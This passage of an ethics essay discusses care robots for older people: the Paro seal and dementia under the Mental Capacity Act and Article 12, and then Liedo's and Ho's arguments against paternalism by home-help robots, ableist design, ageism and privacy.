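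Dworkin would honour Vera's old remark only if it expressed a critical interest. If her dislike of robot pets was only a matter of taste, her taste has changed and nobody need enforce the old one. The case is harder if she had spent her career teaching children to observe animals as they really are, and thought a comforting pretence would degrade her. Dworkin would then have to say that letting her keep Paro overrides her autonomy. Dresser would let her keep it, because she enjoys it now and her younger self never imagined that she would.

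Dresser's answer is more convincing for Vera than for Margo. Taking Paro away would upset Vera every day, and nobody could make her understand the reason, while letting her hold it does nothing irreversible. Jaworska's view that people can still value things after they lose the ability to plan may also support letting her keep it. If Vera worries that Bess is cold and takes pride in tucking her up, she is doing more than enjoying a sensation. But she values looking after an animal, and Paro only imitates one.

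The home can still take her earlier view seriously. It could arrange visits from a real dog and see whether she likes them as much as the seal. It could also forbid staff to coo at her or put her photograph in the newsletter. These measures would remove much of what she found insulting while letting her keep the seal.

### When a resident pushes the seal away

Suppose another resident, George, told his family years ago that he would love a Paro, but today he pushes it off his lap. He wanted one because he expected to enjoy it, and he does not. Pressing it on him would serve neither his experiential interests nor his earlier purpose, even though Dworkin's reasoning might seem to favour his earlier wish.

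The signs a person gives now of what they want therefore matter a great deal, even when they cannot make a competent decision. Researchers distinguish consent, which requires capacity, from assent, a willingness that someone may show by a word or gesture, and from dissent. In the Australian trial, relatives gave written consent for residents who could not, but the assistants still asked for each resident's verbal assent at every session. Inoue and colleagues excluded anyone who showed an aversion to Paro, which was considerate, but their results therefore apply only to people who did not mind it.

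Hung and colleagues treat consent as something to check continually. They count withdrawing or turning away as signs of discomfort, and smiling, leaning forward or reaching out as signs of interest. Carers who know the resident help interpret these signs. In one home, staff had invited only English speakers to sit with Paro. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old who spoke Mandarin, watched and smiled from across the room. The staff had assumed that she would not benefit because they could not easily talk with her in English. When a researcher invited her, she hugged and kissed the seal and told it about her white cat.

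Staff can also misread gestures. George may push Paro away because it is heavy, because he needs the toilet or because it frightens him. Staff should remove it at once, since he loses almost nothing if they do, and might offer it again on another day, perhaps on a table where he can ignore it. If he keeps refusing, they should stop. A resident who sits motionless with Paro on her lap is harder to read, because she may be content or unable to lift it off. A busy carer has a reason to see contentment, so the home should look for signs of enjoyment and not rely on the absence of protest.

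### Capacity in English law

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 determines when others may decide for an adult. It presumes that she has capacity, and carers must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they conclude otherwise. She lacks capacity for a particular decision only if, at that time, an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of the following:

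- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it;
- communicate her decision by any means.

Vera's poor memory does not by itself mean she lacks capacity, because she only needs to remember the relevant information while she decides. Her belief that Paro is a dog is more of a problem. She would have to understand that she was paying for a machine to buy a Paro for several thousand pounds, but to hold one for ten minutes, she arguably needs to understand only that it is something to stroke and that she can give it back. Her false belief could therefore mean that she lacks capacity to buy the seal but can still accept or refuse it this afternoon.

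The Act also protects the right to make unwise decisions. Suppose a resident with mild dementia refuses to use Paro and spends the afternoon pacing and upset, though the seal calmed her the day before. Her carers may think she has chosen badly, but they may not treat her as incapable of deciding merely for that reason. They can ask why she refused, and a strange answer might be grounds for assessing her capacity.

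If Vera lacks capacity, her carers must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity, along with her beliefs and values. Where practicable, they must also consult people such as her daughter. The Act does not rank past wishes above present ones, so it leaves the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser to the person deciding. A valid advance decision to refuse medical treatment is binding, but a robot seal probably does not count as treatment for this purpose. Her carers would therefore have to consider a written statement against robot pets, but they would not be bound by it.

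The law is clearer about George. Using force to make him accept something he is resisting counts as restraint, which the Act permits only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to him and the response is proportionate. It is hard to imagine holding a robot seal on his lap ever meeting those conditions.

### The challenge from Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, states that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity means having rights and being able to exercise them through decisions that the law recognises. Governments must give people the support they need to exercise it, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

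In a 2014 comment, the UN committee that monitors the Convention concluded that tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act discriminate. It said that nobody should lose the right to decide because of how well they understand or weigh information, and that governments should replace decisions made on people's behalf with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, those around her should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

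Critics answer that some people cannot decide even with excellent support, and that without a test of capacity it would be harder to stop a confused resident from signing away her house. The committee relies on safeguards against undue influence, but these may not help a resident who makes the mistake on her own. The Convention is also not directly enforceable in English courts, so a care home must still apply the Act. The committee's approach still suits everyday choices well, because staff don't need a formal finding of incapacity to notice that Mrs Zhang wants to hold the seal.

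Article 12 is less helpful when a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler defines "will" as a person's settled values and "preferences" as what she is inclined to do now, and he would generally give priority to the will. On his reading, Article 12 could support Vera's daughter if the old remark expressed a deep commitment. A reading that gives more weight to present preferences would let Vera keep Paro. If she starts pushing Paro away, her will and preferences agree, and the staff should put it back in the cupboard.

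## A home-help robot and the argument against robot paternalism

Vera's carers make many decisions for her because she can no longer make them herself. ROB-IN, a Spanish research project that ran from December 2021 to November 2024, worked on a robot for older people who can still make their own decisions. They live at home and manage without constant care, but could use more help than public home assistance gives them. Interfering with them needs a stronger justification than interfering with Vera, and the philosopher Belén Liedo argues that a robot is never justified in doing so.

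CIT UPC's *ROB-IN* (2023) describes a robot that would give physical help such as fetching things, encourage contact with relatives, run physical and cognitive exercises, and gather information for carers. A carer could adjust some of its behaviour and would receive reports on changes in the user's habits. Professional carers helped the project's engineers choose tasks, such as picking up dropped glasses and keys. The project aimed to develop the underlying technology rather than a finished product, so designers can still act on ethical advice.

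### Liedo's reasons for "never"

In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) defines well-being as wider possibilities for pleasure and health. She chose these two because a robot can plausibly affect both, by making some hours of the day more pleasant and by helping people deal with their doctors. She understands autonomy relationally, so she considers whether the robot strengthens the abilities and relationships that people need to run their own lives. When autonomy and well-being conflict, she always puts autonomy first.

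Her example is salt. Suppose Carmen, who is 79 and has high blood pressure, salts her dinner against her doctor's advice. She may have forgotten the advice, may feel too well to take it seriously, or may simply have decided to ignore it. Liedo thinks a relative who tried to make her leave out the salt might be acting legitimately, but a robot would not be. She gives four reasons:

1. Carmen's age is no reason to doubt that she can make her own decisions, and neither is an apparently bad choice.
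2. A person may have a relationship with Carmen that makes interfering permissible. A robot cannot have one.
3. Carmen still has relatives, doctors and carers. They can deal with conflicts between her health and her wishes, so nobody needs to leave these to the robot.
4. Running her own life is part of Carmen's well-being, so paternalism damages some of what it is meant to protect.

The first and fourth reasons apply to Carmen's daughter as much as to the robot. If they ruled out all interference, it would be wrong for the daughter to hide the salt too. Liedo leaves open that this might be acceptable, so the difference between the daughter and the robot has to come from the second and third reasons.

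Liedo also concedes more to the paternalist than necessary when she suggests that the robot might know for sure that Carmen should avoid salt. The robot might know what salt does to her blood pressure. But salt gives Carmen pleasure while threatening her health, and Liedo's definition of well-being includes both pleasure and health without saying how to weigh them. The robot therefore cannot work out from medical facts alone whether Carmen would be better off without salt.

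### Ho's argument, premise by premise

Liedo takes her second reason from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*. Ho rejects the idea that people and robots in the same situation always have the same moral reasons to act. He has in mind robots that can follow moral rules without supervision but have no feelings, consciousness or sense of self. His argument runs as follows:

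1. Whether someone may interfere with another person depends on the balance of all the reasons for and against it.
2. Some of these reasons apply only to particular people, because of their relationships.
3. Human beings by default take part in relationships with one another, in which they expect goodwill and respect even from strangers.
4. Taking part gives them a reason to show concern and offer help, sometimes even after the other person has declined it.
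5. Robots without feelings do not take part in such relationships, so they lack this reason.

Ho concludes that, other things being equal, a person has a stronger case than a robot for the same paternalistic act. Sometimes the extra reason will make the act permissible for the person but not for the robot.

Ho illustrates the second premise with James, an obese seven-year-old whose weight endangers his health. His mother, Mary, takes him to a doctor, David. Both adults have a reason to make James lose weight, because losing it would be good for him, and a reason not to, because forcing him would restrict his autonomy. But because Mary is his mother, she might be permitted to force him when David is not.

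The third and fourth premises extend this idea to strangers. Ho draws on P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which describes how people respond to each other's goodwill or indifference with feelings such as gratitude and resentment. Suppose Jane falls on the stairs. She is not badly hurt, but she is in pain and cannot get up for the moment. Charlie, a stranger, sees this and walks away. Ho thinks Charlie probably had no duty to help, but that Jane has reason to resent his indifference.

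In a second version, Charlie comes over to help and Jane waves him away. Ho thinks Charlie could still be justified in offering his hand or asking again whether she needs help, though pulling her to her feet would be less appropriate. Ho calls Charlie's reason for offering again a "human-relative reason" because it comes from the ordinary relationship between human beings. A robot on the stairs would lack this reason, though it would still have the reasons that come from Jane's pain and her refusal.

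A harder case involves Tom, who is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to end his life. Ho supposes that a robot and a passer-by called Rachel would both be justified in stopping him, but finds it less awful if Rachel does it. She acts because she cares about Tom, and if he resents her, she can explain herself or apologise, and he may forgive her. He could not resolve his anger at a robot in this way, because it acts with neither goodwill nor ill will. Experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues fit this intuition, since participants disapproved more of a robot nurse than of a human one for forcing medicine on a patient, although a common reaction does not prove that there is an extra reason against robot paternalism.

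The fourth premise is the weakest. People expect respect from each other as well as goodwill, so when Jane waves Charlie away, their relationship also gives him a reason to leave her alone. Being human may therefore strengthen both the reasons to interfere and the reasons not to, and Ho does not show that it strengthens the former more. His examples also don't easily apply to Carmen's case. Mary has authority over James because he is a child, and asking Jane twice is barely paternalistic, so neither example shows that a daughter may take salt from a competent adult.

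### Whether it matters who helps

One could also object that a reason to help someone applies to anyone who can help, so a robot has a reason to relieve Jane's pain too. Ho agrees, and claims only that a person has an additional reason. He compares a drowning girl's father with a bystander who swims equally well. Both ought to save her, but the father has a stronger reason, and people might criticise him if he waited to see whether the bystander would jump in first.

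This shows whom people would blame most if nobody jumped in, but not that the rescue is better justified when the father does it, because the girl has no objection to being saved by either of them. Relationships plausibly matter more when the person objects. Carmen might put up with her sister moving the salt out of reach but be rightly furious if a waiter did the same. Ho's argument is therefore more convincing for interference than for help in general.

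Ho argues that people's closeness to their robots does not show that a robot can take part in a human relationship, because treating a robot as a person does not make it one and a robot, unlike even a dog, has no feelings of its own. He allows that someone can choose to enter a relationship with a robot, much as a parent chooses to adopt a child, and that this gives the robot reasons it would otherwise lack. But if the owner has willingly accepted the robot's interference, it is no longer paternalistic. Carmen could therefore ask her robot to argue with her about salt, and neither Ho nor Liedo would have grounds to object.

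### A robot that carries out someone else's decision

Suppose Carmen's daughter programs the robot to leave the salt in the cupboard. The robot is then only carrying out the decision of a person who cares about Carmen. Ho accepts that a person can care for someone through a machine, and that Carmen should direct her resentment at her daughter. But he denies that using the robot is morally the same as acting in person. He imagines a father who buys the best available care robot to bring up his daughter. However lovingly the robot behaves, she can reasonably feel that her father doesn't love her enough, because he doesn't spend the time with her himself.

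The comparison misses part of Carmen's complaint. The girl suffers from neglect, but Carmen objects to interference, and she might object just as much if her daughter came to dinner every night and hid the salt herself. In practice, though, a daughter at the table would hear Carmen's reasons and might give in, while the robot would repeat the instruction at every meal. That difference gives relatives a good reason to be more cautious about acting through a robot, and the reason does not depend on Strawson's account of relationships.

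The objection also limits the scope of Ho's argument. He defines robot paternalism as what robots do without human direction or supervision, but today's home robots mostly follow settings that designers, doctors or relatives have chosen. These people do have the relationships that Ho considers important.

Liedo rules out paternalism by robots "in the absence of human supervision", but she too accepts that a robot may take part in a person's paternalistic act, which people should then judge by the standards for human paternalism. How much this allows depends on what counts as supervision. If an instruction that the daughter entered in March still counts in November, the robot may withhold the salt all year, and "never" forbids very little. A better rule would require that a person make the decision each time and be able to answer to Carmen for it.

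### When nobody else can be reached

Liedo's third reason depends on somebody being available to take over. But Carmen lives alone, and her daughter may not answer the phone at three in the morning. If Carmen is unconscious, the robot can call an ambulance without overriding any decision. If she is on the floor with a broken hip, thinking clearly, and tells the robot not to call anyone, Liedo's rule forbids the call. Sorell and Draper, who also rank autonomy first, would make an exception for grave danger.

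Ho would allow exceptions too. He assumes from the start that robot paternalism is sometimes justified, and he accepts that a robot's greater ability to do the job, or the danger to a human helper, can outweigh its lack of a human-relative reason. Liedo reads him as permitting paternalism only within a certain kind of relationship, but Ho defends a weaker claim. His argument supports preferring human intervention but not banning robots from intervening.

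A stroke is different because Carmen may be unable to understand her situation for a few hours, even if she insists, slurring her words, that she is fine. Liedo says that someone who loses the capacity to decide is no longer a suitable user for this kind of robot. That rule might work for lasting dementia, although it would take the robot away just as the person needs more help. It does not cover a single night of confusion. CIT UPC lists early diagnosis of physical and mental problems among ROB-IN's aims, so the robot would be in the home while some users' capacity was changing, and the problem would arise often.

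As with Edith's tablets, designers can avoid most of these conflicts by having the robot's user decide in advance. Carmen might agree that the robot should call an ambulance if she cannot get up or shows signs of a stroke, and she could change that instruction whenever she is thinking clearly. If she refuses any such call, even after someone has explained the risk, the "never" rule would require the robot to respect her refusal. This is a real drawback of the rule, but a competent person who knowingly accepts the danger has a strong claim to be left alone.

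### What the rule forbids at dinner

For Carmen's salt, Liedo's rule would probably give the following results.

| What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|
| Mentions once that her doctor advised less salt | Allowed, because it only informs her |
| Reminds her at every meal because she asked it to | Allowed, because she has consented |
| Goes on reminding her after she has told it to stop | Forbidden |
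| Brings a salt substitute and lets her think it is salt | Forbidden |
| Leaves the salt in the cupboard when she asks for it | Forbidden |
| Reports her salt use to her doctor without her agreement | Forbidden |
| Withholds the salt because her daughter, who is at the table, tells it to | Depends on whether the daughter would be justified in withholding it herself |

The rule therefore leaves the robot plenty of ways to help Carmen eat less salt. It could also suggest recipes that taste good without salt, if she is interested.

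Ho's account of blame would also limit the robot's tone. He imagines a married couple, Will and Lizzy, arguing in a shopping mall about an expensive purchase. Kate, a passer-by, tells Will to listen to his wife, and he can fairly reply that it is none of her business. If the couple argued loudly enough to disturb her, she could complain. Ho argues that a robot on an errand could not complain, because nobody can disrespect it. He concludes that blame from a robot is always meddling, though other reasons might occasionally justify it. On this view, Carmen's robot may tell her what salt does to her arteries but should not scold her for using it. The same reasoning counts against the robot that withheld help from Nina until she was polite.

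### Paternalism that starts with the designers

Designers can be paternalistic long before a robot reaches anyone's home. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) argue in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* that this happens when designers treat disability as a fault for technology to repair. Ableism is prejudice and discrimination against disabled people. The paper defines ableist paternalism as well-meant interference based only on the assumption that disabled people need help because they are disabled. It includes giving unwanted help, treating disabled adults like children, and assuming that they do not know what they want.

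Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, an older woman whose recent stroke has affected her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. If Matthew imposes the robot on her, its mere presence is paternalistic, and if it alerts him without her consent, so is each alert. This makes it hard for Liedo to defend a robot's unauthorised emergency call by saying that it only brings in a human, because the call is itself done to the user without her consent.

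The paper uses the term "robot-mediated paternalism" to keep attention on the people who decided what the robot would do. The term covers any action that involves a robot and aims to benefit the user when she does not want the benefit or does not know about the aim. The user may object to the goal, such as healthier eating, or only to the means, as when María might welcome recipes but not a record of what she eats.

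This definition is broader than Dworkin's because it does not require interference. If a robot quietly straightened a rug so that María would not trip, the robot would count as paternalistic simply because she did not know why it had done so, though few people would object. The definition works better for hidden attempts to change what she does, which she might resist if she knew their purpose.

Ghosh and colleagues look for ableist paternalism at three levels:

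- **Structural factors:** funders, clinicians, engineers and disabled people have unequal power, so some of them have more influence over what counts as a benefit.
- **Design processes:** the people involved settle their disagreements during design, development, deployment and the robot's eventual removal, and prejudice can affect the result at any stage.
- **Interaction:** the robot itself interferes with the user, for example by nudging her or by overriding her commands to a wheelchair.

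Their clearest example of a mistaken goal is the stair-climbing wheelchair. They count it as a "disability dongle", Liz Jackson's term for an impressive device that non-disabled people design for disabled people without understanding what they need. The wheelchair is impractical, and it leaves the building as inaccessible as before. On the medical model of disability, the problem is the person's inability to climb stairs, but critical disability scholars think much of the problem is the stairs themselves and would often prefer a ramp.

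A useless invention is not necessarily paternalistic, though. Someone who wants to visit a friend in an old house might be glad of a stair-climbing wheelchair, and anyone else can decline to buy it. It is paternalistic for an insurer or a relative to impose the chair on someone, or for anyone to decide for her that it is better than the ramp she asked for and spend the ramp money on it. People can also want help with an impairment and still reject ableism. Ko, for example, wanted a robot to feed him and helped to design it.

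The argument is strongest when design limits what users can choose later. If the engineers assume that worried relatives should receive every alert, María may have no way to turn the alerts off. She must then either accept them or return the robot and lose its reminders. The designers have already made the decision for her, so nobody needs to override her at home.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that designers openly acknowledge differences in power, treat disabled people as experts on their own needs, and consider changing the environment before trying to change the person. They also plan a checklist of questions to make designers state the reasons for each decision. Designers using it might discover that nobody had asked a disabled person whether the alerts were useful. But the checklist would not settle what to do if María and Matthew still disagree after discussing everything.

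The paper leaves that question open. Matthew should presume that María has the capacity to decide about the robot, despite her memory trouble. If she does, he may tell her how worried he is and offer to pay for a simpler alarm that she controls, but he should not install the robot against her will.

### Ageism that means well

Prejudice about age can lead to the same mistakes. Liedo is more concerned with what she calls masked ageism, which comes from good intentions, than with open contempt for older people. Designers may assume that all older people want the same help. In Liedo's example, a robot that takes over the cooking might please one user but deprive another of something she has enjoyed all her life.

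Too much help can also weaken people's confidence in their own decisions, as Formosa warned. Liedo uses the term "pathogenic vulnerability", from Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, for when a flawed attempt to help a vulnerable person makes her more vulnerable or creates a new weakness. Services that set older people apart can cut them off from everyone else, so Liedo wants robots to help users stay in touch with other people.

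For *When to Explain* (2026), ROB-IN researchers Love, Bermejo and colleagues had eight residents of sheltered housing, with an average age of 82, ask a robot to fetch objects in their own homes. Some did not recognise themselves in the designers' idea of an older user and thought the robot would better suit people with reduced mobility. Others wanted to tell the robot where to look, because they knew where they kept their things. The study was small and concerned how robots should explain their failures, but it shows why age alone is a poor guide to what someone needs.

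Liedo's remedy is to personalise the robot and decide its tasks together with the user and the people close to her. A questionnaire on the first day is not enough for this, because preferences can change. At home, Love and colleagues' participants tended to prefer short explanations. When six of them later discussed the robot in two groups of three, one group now favoured longer explanations, partly because a talking robot felt like company, while the other wanted almost none. Designers should therefore let people revise their choices after living with the robot.

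Each way of fitting a robot to its user also has drawbacks. Andriella and colleagues point out that robots built for an "average" user can reproduce their designers' biases, but that asking people to choose every setting puts those with less time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage. A robot that learns users' preferences by itself spares them the effort but has to collect more information about them. Liedo acknowledges this trade-off with data protection and would let the user's preferences and situation guide the balance.

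Liedo also recommends the "successful aging" model, which emphasises an active life and social ties over biological decline. It avoids treating everyone over 75 as frail, but a designer could easily turn it into another standard that users must meet. A man who likes to spend his afternoons alone with the newspaper is not aging badly, and his robot should not keep urging him to go to a dance class.

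### Privacy as a support for autonomy

Monitoring can change Carmen's decisions even if nobody overrides them. If she knows the robot records how much salt she uses, she may leave it out to avoid a lecture from her doctor. She makes the choice herself, but under pressure she would not feel if the robot weren't recording. Liedo therefore treats privacy partly as a condition of autonomy. She defines intimate privacy as the ability to be left alone when one wants to be, and argues that people need it to reflect, weigh information and feel free from pressure.

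A robot can intrude on this privacy even when it records nothing, because people tend to respond to robots as if someone were there. Liedo cites research by Daseul Yang and colleagues, who found that a robot's gaze, its distance from people and how clearly it signals its intentions all affect their sense of privacy. They recommend that a robot turn away when someone is undressed or seems to be having a private conversation. But the robot has to look or listen to notice these situations, so turning away is not enough. Liedo adds that users should always be able to send the robot away or stop what it is doing.

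European data protection law applies to the robot's records, but Liedo does not think a signed consent form settles whether those records support the user's autonomy. Health information can support autonomy by helping people understand their own condition. For example, the records might show that Carmen now gets up four times a night, and she could mention this to her doctor. Liedo requires such information to be understandable and relevant to the person's health. She also requires that the person want it, because people have a right not to know.

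She would let the robot share health information only if it is strictly relevant to the user's care, the recipients are people the user trusts, and the user takes an active part. ROB-IN's planned reports to carers would need to meet these conditions. Carmen should be able to see a report before anyone else does, correct it and decide who receives it. If she wants her doctor but not her daughter to know about her nights, the robot should not tell her daughter, even if her daughter is paying for the robot.
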